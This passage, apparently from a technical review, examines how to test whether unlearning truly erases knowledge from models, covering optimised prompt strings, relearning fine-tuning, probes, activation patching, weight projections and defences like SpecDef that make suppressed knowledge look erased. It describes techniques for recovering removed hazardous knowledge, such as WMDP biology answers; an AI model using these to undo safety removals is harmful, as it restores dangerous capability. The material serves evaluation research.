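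The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Picking one of them takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so a 100-token string can hold about 1,500 bits. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits. Feng and colleagues multiply 1,300 questions by 2 bits and by 55% to get 1,430 bits, just under the string's capacity.

That figure is too high, because a model that guesses will get a quarter of the questions right without help. A string that spelled out 520 answers and left the model to guess the other 780 would already produce 55% accuracy, and it would need only 1,040 bits. More efficient codes spread the errors over all the questions. Rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits that can reproduce data with a given rate of error. For accuracy p on four-way questions, the minimum per question is

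2 − h(p) − (1 − p)·log₂ 3

where h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). At p = 0.55 this is about 0.29 bits, or 380 bits for 1,300 questions. The string could hold nearly four times as much, so the corrected count makes it easier for a prompt to supply the answers than Feng and colleagues suggest.

But a string long enough to encode the answers may not contain them. Łucki and colleagues optimised their strings on fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, so any information about the other answers must have come from elsewhere. It could have come from the unlearned model, because the search depends on that model's responses. It could also have come from the base model, because the search selects for strings that bring the unlearned model's activations closer to the base model's. However, the search compares activations only on the chosen questions, so it seems unlikely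 to transfer the base model's answers to more than a thousand others.

A few examples can still have a large effect if they show which of its existing abilities a model should use. In model A, changing one weight brings back 664 bits of birth years. Donoway and colleagues similarly explain that one or a few examples may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, if they only need to show which kind of answer to give. On this view, the recovered answers most likely come from the unlearned model itself.

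The string could also give the model a shortcut. If the correct option is usually the longest, a string optimised on seven questions could make the model favour long options, which would take very few bits and raise its score across the whole test. Counting bits can therefore make it implausible that the string lists the answers one by one, but it can't rule out a simple rule that works on many questions.

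In a follow-up experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted. They then optimised a string on that model using seven questions. Putting this string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

Nobody had removed any knowledge from the original model, so an optimised prompt can raise a score by 14 percentage points without reversing any unlearning. The experiment does not show that the string contained answers, because the original model may have had more biology knowledge than its first score reflected, or the string may have improved how it handled multiple-choice questions. A useful comparison would be to optimise a string in the same way on a model that had not been trained on the answers. If that string raised the original model's score by as much, the overfitted model's knowledge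 would not explain the rise.

### Right letters and wrong explanations

The score also depends on how the tester reads the answer. With an Enhanced GCG string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took its most probable letter as the answer, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. After fine-tuning, accuracy similarly returned to the base model's level when they compared the probabilities of the letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially for models treated with NPO.

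Feng and colleagues conclude that the letter scores may overstate what a model knows. This is a good reason to report both scores, but a high letter score is still evidence of knowledge when the written score is low. Choosing the right option also takes information, and if neither shortcuts nor the test supplied that information, it was in the weights. The written score is more relevant to whether someone could use the model to do harm.

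Reading a model's explanations can also help. In an informal experiment on two Llama models, one treated with RMU and the other with a variant of it, removing a single direction from the activations corrected many answers to WMDP biology questions. In a sample of these corrected answers, the model's explanation supported the answer only 40% of the time for one model and 47% for the other. But the rates were only 63% and 60% even for questions the models answered correctly both before and after the removal. Much of the mismatch therefore came from damage done by removing the direction, and does not show that the corrected answers were lucky guesses.

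### Recovery from similar sentences

Some harmless training texts bring back forgotten facts more readily than others. To find out why, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, removed ten TOFU authors from a 7-billion-weight Llama model and tried to recover the authors' full names. They fine-tuned one copy on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. They fine-tuned another on questions that asked for different authors' full names, worded much like the questions about the forgotten authors.

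The questions about the same authors contained the forgotten names. But after 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on those questions recovered nothing, while a few steps of training on other authors' names brought the forgotten names back. The same happened with NPO and a third removal method.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues explain this by separating the fixed wording of an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", from the name itself. As removal went on, the model's loss rose more on the fixed wording than on the name. Training on other authors' names restored the wording, and the forgotten names returned with it. Training on these similar sentences also changed the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would have. In the formula for a small training step, this corresponds to a large product of the two gradients.

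As a control, Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had been trained on TOFU without the ten authors. It produced none of the names after 11, 23, 35 or 47 steps with either set of examples, so the names that returned in the unlearned model were already in its weights before the fine-tuning.

TOFU can therefore give misleading results with multiple-choice questions, because a model can learn to choose more of the right options even for authors it has never seen. It can give reliable results with questions that ask for an author's name, because a model can't learn to produce "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from other authors' names.

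Yoon, Hong and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark, BLUR, whose results had suggested that knowledge returns more readily when the training text is on the same subject. BLUR's training sets differed in size, so models trained on the larger sets took more steps. When they compared the best results within the same number of steps, filler text such as "Lorem ipsum", which cannot teach a model the plot of a novel, restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as passages about the subject did. However, they measured recovery by word overlap with the base model's answers, and some of that overlap may simply come from the model writing ordinary sentences again.

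### Subtracting what the test teaches

When a test might teach something, the tester can subtract the control's gain from the unlearned model's gain:

G = (u₁ − u₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the unlearned model's accuracy before and after the test, and c₀ and c₁ are the control's. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences.

Suppose both models start at 27% on four-choice questions, and fine-tuning on other questions raises the unlearned model to 52% and the control to 36%. The unlearned model gained 25 points and the control gained 9, so G is 16. The control's 9 points are an estimate of what the test taught, and the remaining 16 are an estimate of what it recovered.

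The calculation assumes that an unlearned model that had really lost the facts would have learned exactly as much from the test as the control did. G may understate the surviving knowledge if removal damaged the unlearned model's ability to learn, and may overstate it if the fine-tuning repairs general damage that the control never had.

The starting scores matter too. Xiao and colleagues caution that gains are hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies, and they also compare models that start at nearly the same accuracy. Rearranging the formula shows why this helps:

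G = (u₁ − c₁) + (c₀ − u₀)

Suppose the unlearned model's score rises from 26% to 58% and the control's from 41% to 50%. G is 23 points, but the unlearned model finishes only 8 points ahead. The other 15 points come from its lower starting score. If removal had pushed the unlearned model's score below what it could reach using permitted knowledge, those 15 points might only show that it can make educated guesses again. In that case, the 8-point lead is the better estimate of forbidden knowledge.

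Starting scores can differ by about this much in practice. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before any relearning, a Llama model treated with RMU scored 25.9% on WMDP biology, while Deep Ignorance, a model trained on filtered data, scored 40.8%. Deep Ignorance comes from a different base model, so it is not a matched control, but its score suggests that a model can do much better than guessing without having seen the dangerous material.

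Their experiment also shows that a strong test can teach a model a great deal. At the highest learning rate they tried, the filtered model went from 40.8% to 61.8% in about 126 steps, while the RMU model passed 60% in about 23. Because Rosati and colleagues recorded how many steps each model took to pass 60%, the final scores are weak evidence of which model started with more knowledge. The step counts are better evidence, though some of the difference between them may come from the base models.

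A matched control is a retrained reference, which hardly anyone can afford to train for a large model. A tester without one could use facts that the same model never learned as the control, as Yang and Yeung do in their screen. For example, the tester could invent a second group of people with birth years, train the unlearned model on some people from both groups, and then ask about the rest. Its accuracy on the remaining invented people would show what the test taught. Any damage to the model would affect both groups, so the tester would not need to assume that two different models learn equally well. The tester would instead have to assume that the invented facts are as easy to guess as the real ones, which is reasonable for birth years but much less so for virology.

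The best protection is to ask for facts that are almost impossible to guess, because then the control's gain will be close to zero. If the questions are easier to guess, the tester needs many of them. Each accuracy measured on 157 questions, the size of the held-out sets in Deeb and Roger's experiments, has a standard error of up to 4 points. Since G combines four accuracies, its standard error can reach 8 points if the errors are independent, and a G of 16 would be only twice that. With 1,300 questions, G's standard error is at most 2.8 points. Asking both models the same questions usually reduces it further.

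### How a test can miss knowledge that is still there

#### Slowed training

Some removal methods make a model harder to fine-tune, so a test at only one learning rate can miss knowledge that another rate would bring back. Rosati and colleagues trained a TAR model for 510 steps at their lowest learning rate, and its WMDP biology score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7%. At a learning rate five times as high, the score reached 60.9% in about 126 steps.

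They also built a defence, SpecDef, that changes how a model trains without changing its output. It makes part of a layer's weights much larger and adds another layer that cancels the increase. In a simplified example, a model that multiplies its input by a single weight of 1 has that weight replaced by two, 10,000 and 1/10,000, whose product is still 1. The gradient for the small weight is now 10,000 times as large, and any change in that weight is multiplied by 10,000 before it reaches the output. One step of plain gradient descent on that weight therefore moves the output 100 million times as far as before, which wrecks the model. A learning rate low enough to prevent this would leave most of the other weights almost unchanged.

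Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a model treated with ELM. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's WMDP biology score above 60% at all five learning rates, in 20 to 120 steps. With SpecDef's multiplier set to 10,000, fine-tuning ruined the model within about 10 steps at every rate, and its score stayed at or below 20%. SpecDef had not erased anything, since it leaves the model's answers essentially unchanged and anyone with the weights can undo it by multiplying the paired layers back together. A tester who ran only the fine-tuning could not have told this from erasure.

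#### The wrong training examples

A tester can also choose examples that don't restore the suppressed facts. In Yoon, Hong and colleagues' experiment, someone who fine-tuned only on other questions about the forgotten authors could have concluded that 50 steps of gradient ascent had erased the names. The format of the training data also affects recovery. Feng and colleagues applied NPO to one model using multiple-choice questions and RMU to another using documents, then fine-tuned both on retained material in each format. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning format matched the one used for removal.

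This makes a promising defence harder to interpret. Yoon, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword the questions to be forgotten in many ways before removal, so that the procedure could not succeed just by suppressing one kind of sentence. After 50 steps of removal, training on other authors' names no longer brought back the forgotten ones. The procedure may have erased the names, or the rewording may have blocked only the particular way this test recovers them.

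#### Facts hidden one by one

Deeb and Roger's split-fact test can miss facts that a model suppresses separately, because the tester trains the model on some facts and checks it on others. To find such a fact, the tester has to train the model on it directly and measure how quickly the model learns it.

Suppose model A has a separate closed gate for each person, model B has only an adjustable score for each person and answer, and both train with a learning rate of 0.1. One step of training on a person's birth year opens A's gate and makes the correct year the most probable answer. In B, the same step raises the correct year's score by about 0.1 and lowers the score for "I don't know" by slightly less, so B needs nearly 50 steps to overcome the 8-point gap. Both models end up with the right answer, but A reaches it in far fewer steps because the year was already in its table.

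Real models also show this effect. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training a model on the identifiers of medical terms. Some identifiers were already present in the model, although it did not reliably give them when always choosing its most probable answer. This latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of how quickly the model learned an identifier. Comparing learning speeds can therefore detect facts that were hidden separately, but not if the removal method itself changes the speed of training, as TAR and SpecDef do.

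#### Damaged models

A badly damaged model can also look resistant to relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes a way to detect such damage. TRIAGE measures how sensitive the loss on a text is to a small change in each weight, squares these sensitivities, and averages them over many texts. It then compares the results for the base model and the unlearned model, on both the forgotten material and ordinary encyclopedia text. A large difference on the ordinary text suggests general damage.

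The table groups the 11 Llama models from the TRIAGE relearning attack by this measure. The last column shows how much accuracy each group regained on the forgotten subjects.

| Shift after removal | Methods | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero on forgotten material | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Large on forgotten material, small on ordinary text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
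| Large on ordinary text | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 points |

A model can thus show a small gain either because it had hardly lost anything or because it is broken. The model treated with ATU regained nothing for the first reason. Scores from before the test would identify such a model, and a test of general ability would identify a broken one.

TRIAGE cannot show that a method removed knowledge. A large shift on forgotten material could come from removal, from suppression, or from the model storing or expressing the knowledge differently. Among the 11 models, those with larger shifts on this material tended to regain more of it (rank correlation 0.65), so a large shift does not guarantee lasting removal.

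#### Facts that ordinary questions never reach

A model can also store text without being able to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of those people. When each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models memorised the texts but mostly could not answer questions about the other half. They could answer those questions when the training data described each person in several ways.

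No one had tried to remove anything from these models, but their fine-tuning worked the same way as a relearning test that trains a model on questions about some people and then tests it on questions about others. Such a test could therefore miss facts that the model had memorised from a single source, such as the only web page that mentions a private person. Asking the model to continue the original text might still recover those facts.

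### What a failed attempt at recovery rules out

A relearning test gives a lower bound on what the weights contained. If an unlearned model gives 15 of 20 held-out birth years while the control gives none, at least about 15 of them were in the weights. If the unlearned model gives none either, all 20 could still be there.

A failed recovery attempt is evidence of a limit on how much someone could recover by the same method. For example, a developer might report that they fine-tuned the model for up to 500 steps at five learning rates, using examples that matched the forgotten facts in subject and wording, and that its accuracy on held-out facts never exceeded the control's by more than 3 points. This result supports a claim of fine-tuning resistance within that budget.

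A longer test might recover much more. By Xiao and colleagues' formula, training that reverses 2% of a change in 10 steps can reverse 90% in 1,000. Real training may not follow the formula over that range, but a developer who reports only a short test has given no reason to expect that a longer one would recover as little.

Longer fine-tuning makes the test stronger, but it also teaches the model more. It disturbs the rest of the model too, as Yang and Yeung found with their reacquisition test. Eventually the control may learn the answers as well as the unlearned model does, and then the difference between them disappears even if some knowledge had survived. The tester should therefore compare the two models throughout training, not only at the end.

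Knowing how often the test recovers suppressed knowledge also helps a tester interpret a failure to recover any. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's knowledge is only suppressed, and that the test recovers suppressed knowledge in 90% of the models that have it. If the test recovers nothing, the probability of suppression falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If the test recovers suppressed knowledge in only 20% of such models, the probability falls only to 44%.

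A tester can estimate the detection rate by planting facts in a model and suppressing them, but the estimate applies only to that kind of suppression. A test that recovers 90% of facts hidden by gradient ascent may recover nothing from a model protected by SpecDef, and the 9% figure would then be much too low.

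## Does looking inside the model settle it?

Looking inside a model can show that it still contains knowledge it no longer expresses, sometimes even when no prompt brings that knowledge out. It can't yet show that the knowledge is gone, because each method finds knowledge only in a particular form, such as a readable pattern in the activations or a list of related words in the weights, and the model may store it in another. One method also finds "forgotten" knowledge in a model retrained without the forgotten data.

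### Reading facts from the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. To look for birth years, a tester could ask an unlearned model about many people, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict whether each person was born before 1950. The probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results, and checks whether the total is above a threshold. The tester then tries the probe on people it was not trained on.

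A probe could score well just by guessing people's ages from their first names, which go in and out of fashion. The tester should therefore repeat the procedure on a never-trained control. If the probe does clearly better on the unlearned model than on the control, the unlearned model's weights still contain something about the birth years.

A probe can find knowledge that no question reveals. In model A, for example, a probe could read any of the 100 birth years just before the closed gate, while model B has no birth years to read.

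Suppose the developer had instead put the gate in front of the table, so that questions never reached it. The years would never appear in the activations, so the probe would do no better than on model B, although all 100 would still be in the weights. RMU's noise may have a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that probes on RMU models identified the answers to WMDP questions only slightly more often than guessing would, but jailbreaks and fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back.

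A probe may also read information that has no effect on the model's answers. If the year came from neither the prompt nor the probe's training data, it was in the weights, and the claim of erasure is false even if the model never uses it. But the same result could be a false alarm for a developer who cares only about what users can get out of the model.

### Measuring what a removal method leaves behind

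Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used probes to compare models before and after removal. They probed for whether a text belonged to the forget set, not for the facts themselves. The probes could still identify forget-set texts after every major removal method they tested.

To measure how much of this information survived, Goel and colleagues split it into parts. Let Y be 1 if a text was in the forget set and 0 if not. Let B be the base model's activations for the text, and U the unlearned model's. Then

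I(Y; B) = (information only in B) + (information in both)

I(Y; U) = (information only in U) + (information in both)

They call the information only in B "unlearned knowledge" and the information in both "residual knowledge". To estimate residual knowledge, they train one probe on B and another on U, penalizing the probes whenever they disagree about a text. The better the probes can predict Y while agreeing, the more information the two models share. The estimate is a lower bound, because better probes might find more.

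The table shows their results in bits for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU.

| Removal method | Unlearned | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained reference | not reported | 0.002 |

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. If half the texts came from the forget set, 0.41 bits would correspond to a reader who was right about 86% of the time. Accuracy would be about 67% for RMU and 53% for the retrained reference. It is reassuring that the measure is close to zero for the reference, which never trained on the texts.

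The other figures are less precise than they look. The unlearned and residual parts should add up to all the information in the base model's activations, so their total should be the same for every unlearning method. But it is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU.

A removal method can also create the signal that these probes detect. If gradient ascent mostly teaches a model to respond as if it did not know the forget-set material, as Ren and colleagues concluded, something in the activations must mark that material, and a probe could detect this mark even if every fact were gone. The decomposition would count the mark as shared information if the base model's activations also revealed which texts were in the forget set, even in a completely different way. Probes that predicted facts such as an author's birthplace or profession would avoid this problem, and Goel and colleagues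 recommend that future work examine specific sensitive attributes.

The measure helps predict which models are vulnerable. Across three model families, its correlation with attack success was between 0.60 and 0.71 for fine-tuning attacks, and between 0.45 and 0.56 for attacks that remove a direction from the activations. A standard membership test did worse in every comparison. But a low value is weak evidence of erasure. RMU had the lowest residual of the removal methods, yet Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning test recovered even invented birthdays after RMU.

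### Putting the missing activations back

Testers can also change a model's activations and see whether the forgotten answers return. In a technique called patching, they run the base model and the unlearned model on the same input, copy some of the base model's activations into the unlearned model, and let its later layers finish the calculation.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried a version of this on image classifiers. They took a model pretrained on a large collection of pictures, fine-tuned it to sort pictures into ten classes, and used 12 methods to make it forget one class, such as birds. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. This let them pick out features that responded mainly to birds. If such a feature had the value o in the original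 model and u in the unlearned one, they replaced u with

u + 10·(o − u)

They did this separately at three layers. Two of the methods had reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, and the change raised it to 100% at every layer. Accuracy rose above 80% at one or more layers for eight of the 12 methods, and for the same eight in a second experiment with pictures of petrol pumps.

One of those eight methods was retraining on the other nine classes. The retrained model's accuracy on birds went from 0% to as much as 99.6%. Jang, Lee and colleagues conclude that features from pretraining had survived. This is plausible because their retraining started from the pretrained model, which had probably seen many birds. Accuracy stayed at 0% for a method that resets some layers before retraining, which also fits their explanation.

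But pretraining could not have taught the model which of its ten new outputs meant "bird", and nobody showed it a labelled bird afterwards. Some of the restored accuracy therefore probably comes from the test itself. The factor of 10 makes this more likely because it pushes features far beyond their original values. For example, if o is 5 and u is 1, the new value is 41. A model that had never seen a bird at any stage would be a better control.

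Patching can supply the answer it is meant to find. If a tester copies the output of the birth-year table from the base model into model B, model B will give the right year even though its own weights contain none of the years. The test would be much more informative if the tester made the same change for every person, such as opening model A's gate. That change contains no birth years, so any that appear must come from the model.

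A tester can look inside the model for whatever blocks the answers. Suppose a removal procedure leaves the table alone but adds a unit that raises the score of "I don't know" for all 100 people. The tester can measure how each unit affects the score of the correct year, find the units that began to work against it after the removal, and switch them off. If the procedure had erased the years, switching off units would not bring them back.

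Choosing one unit to switch off provides very little information. Llama 2 7B has 352,256 units in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, so picking one takes about 18 bits. Twenty birth years contain about 133 bits. If switching off one unit restores 20 birth years that the tester didn't use to find that unit, nearly all of that information must have been in the weights. If it restores none, the years may have been erased, or several units may be blocking them.

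### Reading words from the weights

Methods that examine the weights directly can find knowledge that never reaches the activations. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, do this for the feed-forward layers. Each unit in such a layer has a fixed list of numbers, v, in the weights. The layer's output is the sum of these lists, each multiplied by how active its unit is:

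output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The lists v are the same for every input, unlike the activities m. To produce an answer, the model scores every token by multiplying its final activations by a table with one row per token. Hong and colleagues multiply each v by the same table to see which tokens it would favour on its own. One unit in Llama 2 7B gave high scores to "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row" and "Herm".

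They searched all the units of Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B for clear cases like this. A simple score ruled out 30% of the units, GPT-4 rated the rest, and the researchers checked the best ones by hand. They then added random noise to each candidate and kept it only if the model's answers about the candidate's concept changed substantially while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 "concept vectors" on subjects such as Netflix, UFOs and the Olympic Games.

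Hong and colleagues then applied several removal methods. Methods based on gradient ascent and NPO greatly changed the models' answers about the concepts but barely changed the vectors. About 198 of a vector's 200 highest-scoring tokens stayed the same in Llama, and about 196 did in OLMo. MEMIT, a method for editing particular facts, changed the vectors more, replacing roughly 20 to 30 of the 200 tokens in Llama. The published version of the paper, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), likewise concludes that existing methods mostly suppress these vectors while the model is running.

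The activations support this conclusion, though less strongly than they might seem to. For ten concepts in Llama, the average activity of the concept's unit was 2.50 in the base model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after another method, DPO. Two jailbreak prompts raised the DPO figure to 2.03 and 2.16. But the same prompts raised activity even more in the base model, to 3.34 and 3.58, so they did not specifically reverse the removal. Questions in a less common language lowered the activity in all three models.

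Vocabulary projection does not depend on the input, so it would find model A's birth years whether the gate came before or after the table. However, it finds only knowledge that a single unit stores in a form resembling a list of words. Hong and colleagues chose concepts with clear vectors, and they note that models often mix several concepts together.

Destroying a concept vector doesn't erase the concept either. When Hong and colleagues did this in Llama, the similarity between the model's new and original answers about the concept fell to 0.46, where 1 means identical. Gradient difference lowered it to 0.13 while leaving the vector nearly intact. Much of the knowledge must have been elsewhere in the weights, so damage to the vector is poor evidence of erasure. Finding the vector intact is still good evidence of suppression.

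### Comparing activations with those of retrained models

A tester who has retrained reference models can check whether an unlearned model processes inputs the same way those models do. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made this comparison for image classifiers that were meant to forget one class of pictures. They trained ten reference models that differed only in the random choices made during training, because two correct retrainings don't produce identical activations.

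Their main measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. To compare two models, it first lists how similar each model's activations are for every pair of pictures. It then compares the two lists, giving 1 if they match apart from overall scale and 0 if they are unrelated. On the forgotten pictures, the ten retrained reference models typically scored between 0.78 and 0.84 against one another. An eleventh, kept aside as a check, scored 0.80. All seven removal methods scored 0.63 or less.

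The activations also moved differently than they did under retraining. A method called SCRUB shifted the average activations for forgotten pictures in nearly the same direction as retraining did, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. For retained pictures, the similarity was −0.28, so SCRUB shifted those activations partly in the opposite direction. The eleventh retrained model scored 0.96 for forgotten pictures and 0.54 for retained ones.

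These differences show that the models differ internally from retrained ones. Yong and colleagues tested whether the models still retained information about the forgotten class by fine-tuning some of them on five forgotten pictures and counting the epochs, or passes through the training data, until accuracy on the class reached 90%.

| Model | CKA on forgotten pictures | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed |
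|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained references | 0.78 to 0.84 | 7 of 10 | 44 to 48 |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15 to 16 |
| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25 to 35 |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4 to 5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | not reached |

POUR-D and SSD relearned the class faster than the references did, which suggests they had kept something useful. But a model's distance from the references does not measure how much it kept. Amnesiac was by far the least similar to the references and never relearned the class, while POUR-D was the most similar and relearned it sooner than SSD. SCRUB's speed is misleading because its accuracy on every other class had fallen to zero by then, so it may simply have learned to give every picture the forgotten label.

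An unlearned model can differ from the references because of damage, a mark left by the removal procedure or surviving knowledge, and CKA does not distinguish between these causes. Yong and colleagues also caution that a model within the normal range may not have forgotten everything. The comparison therefore tests only whether the unlearned model matches retrained models, and it needs several references.

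*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearning leaves detectable "fingerprints" in language models' behaviour and internal activations. These fingerprints can show that someone applied a removal procedure, but not whether it worked.

### Deletions that a test cannot see

A test can also miss a real deletion. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, using 502 retrained image classifiers. To delete a picture, they retrained a model without it, so any failure to detect the deletion was an error in the test.

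For the pet pictures, the last hidden layer's activations had 512 dimensions, but only 36 of these directions affected the model's predictions. For 7.8% of the pictures, the test missed the deletion when it used those 36 directions but detected it when it used more. For one picture of a cocker spaniel, the test began to detect the deletion at 256 directions, but there it also raised false alarms for two of 50 models that had trained on the picture.

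Using more directions did not always help. With 384 or more, the spaniel test exceeded its 5% limit on false alarms, and the test missed a picture of a bulldog at every setting. The 7.8% is also rough, because Luo and colleagues had only one retrained model for each deleted picture and tried ten settings, so some of the extra detections may be due to luck.

They also prove a limit on how many different deletions a test can tell apart. Suppose the tester summarises the models' responses as a list of numbers. For each of n facts, the tester calculates a score by multiplying the numbers in the list by fixed weights and adding them up. A fact's score should be at least a when that fact is deleted, and between −b and b when any other fact is deleted. Let ρ be b/a, the largest false response allowed as a fraction of the correct one. Let r be the rank, which is the number of independent directions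 in which the lists vary from one deletion to another. Then

r ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

If ρ is 0, the test needs n directions, one for each fact. Allowing small false responses reduces the number, because a space can hold many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. With 256 facts and ρ = 0.1, the test needs at least 73 directions. This bound levels off at 1/ρ², or 100 in this case, but a second bound keeps growing as the number of facts increases:

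r ≥ c·log n / (ρ²·log(1/ρ))

Here c is a fixed positive constant, and ρ must be at least 1/√n and less than 1/2. Squaring the number of facts doubles the bound.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that generates pairs of one colour and one shape, drawn from 16 colours and 16 shapes. They retrain it without one of the 256 pairs, such as the red circle, and a tester draws 1,020 samples from it. If the tester counts how often each colour and each shape appears, the result is 32 counts. Only 30 of them can vary independently, because the colour counts must add up to 1,020 and so must the shape counts.

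The first bound implies that some wrong deletion must score at least 17% as high as the right one. In the experiment, the highest-scoring wrong deletion averaged 77.5% of the right one's score, because deleting the red square makes red rarer just as deleting the red circle does. The tester could not reliably identify any of the 256 deletions. When the tester counted complete pairs in the same samples, that figure fell to 0.4%, and the tester reliably identified all 256.

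The bound applies only to scores that are weighted sums, and having enough directions does not guarantee success. Because log n grows slowly, the bound is unlikely to be the main obstacle for someone who can see thousands of a language model's activations. A more practical lesson is to avoid discarding information too early. Luo and colleagues' test still identified nothing when they expanded the separate colour and shape counts into 288 more complicated features, but it identified every deletion when they applied the same expansion to each sample before averaging.

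Partial deletions are harder to rule out. Suppose a developer must remove two records but removes only one. A score that responds to that one record will rise, and the removal will look complete. A tester who compares the result only with deletions of unrelated records will miss this weakness. In a set of 16 records, the largest false response from the best possible scores for pairs was 14% when the comparisons shared no record with the request, and 43% when some shared one.

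### More than one explanation for the same answer

Some researchers try to explain how a model produces an answer by looking for a circuit, a small set of components that still produces the answer when they switch off the rest of the model. Finding the circuit behind a forgotten fact would let them check whether the removal had destroyed it, but more than one circuit can produce the same answer on its own.

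Suppose a model stores the WHO's founding year in two places, P and Q, and answers "1948" if either supplies it. An investigator who finds P has a correct explanation of how the model can produce 1948, but deleting P leaves the year in Q.

In the terms of identification theory, the test identifies the claim that the model contains the year, because that claim is true on every explanation that fits. It does not identify which circuit is responsible. It also does not identify whether deleting P would erase the year, since that is true of a model that has only P but false of one that also has Q. The investigator could delete P and ask the question again, but this would reveal Q only if it is active, not if it is behind a closed gate.

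One reply is that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes the model. That is reasonable for someone who wants to control the model's behaviour, but to show erasure, the explanation would have to predict the effect of every change an attacker might make, including fine-tuning. Another reply is to demand a complete explanation that includes all the backups. But checking every pair of feed-forward units in Llama 2 7B would take about 62 billion tests, and a fact might have more than two copies.

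Experiments give other reasons for caution. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which an edit's success did not depend on whether it targeted the weights that localisation methods had picked out. Jang, Lee and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can extract features even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore not enough to show that a model has knowledge.

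### Models in which the location is known

Researchers cannot properly check a method for locating knowledge by comparing it with another such method, because both could be wrong in the same way. Boglioni and colleagues avoid this problem by deciding in advance where a model will store some facts.

The researchers took OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and continued their training on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and gave each group a different, randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Training on texts about a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change them all. Three groups supplied the facts to forget, and the other three the facts to keep.

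Boglioni and colleagues then applied three removal methods and checked which weights had changed. They scored each method by how often a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups showed more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which first choose parts of the model to edit, scored between 0.500 and 0.501. SimNPO, which can change any weight, scored between 0.512 and 0.516. A fourth method, OracleGrad, scored about 0.91 because the researchers specified which weights it should change.

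The results for AlphaEdit and MemFlex are weaker evidence against these methods than they seem. The chosen weights were scattered at random across the eligible parts of the model, so a method that selects whole layers or modules could hardly score above 0.5, even if it chose well. Boglioni and colleagues also skipped AlphaEdit's usual search for the right layers and relied on earlier findings about which ones to edit.

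SimNPO's score is more informative because SimNPO can adjust each weight separately. In the smaller model, SimNPO reduced the share of correct tokens in the forgotten email addresses to 17.7%, but it spread its changes almost evenly across the weights that stored those addresses and the weights that didn't.

Boglioni and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times about each forgotten person. The AlphaEdit and MemFlex models leaked many email addresses, the SimNPO models leaked fewer, and the OracleGrad models leaked the fewest. This suggests that changing the right weights makes removal more robust. But the SimNPO and OracleGrad models were equally resistant to leaking phone and driving-licence numbers. SimNPO had also lowered the larger model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 25 to 31 points, so some of its resistance may come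 from damage to the model.

LACUNA tests which weights removal methods change. It does not measure the accuracy of probes, patching or circuit analysis, although researchers could use its models for that. Facts forced into a random 5% of the weights may differ from facts a model learns in the usual way. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store a memory in any small set of weights. For sensitive data, they suggest that developers confine what the model memorises to chosen weights or modules from the start, so they know where to look when somebody asks them to remove it.

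## Would the full weights be enough, or is a record of training needed?

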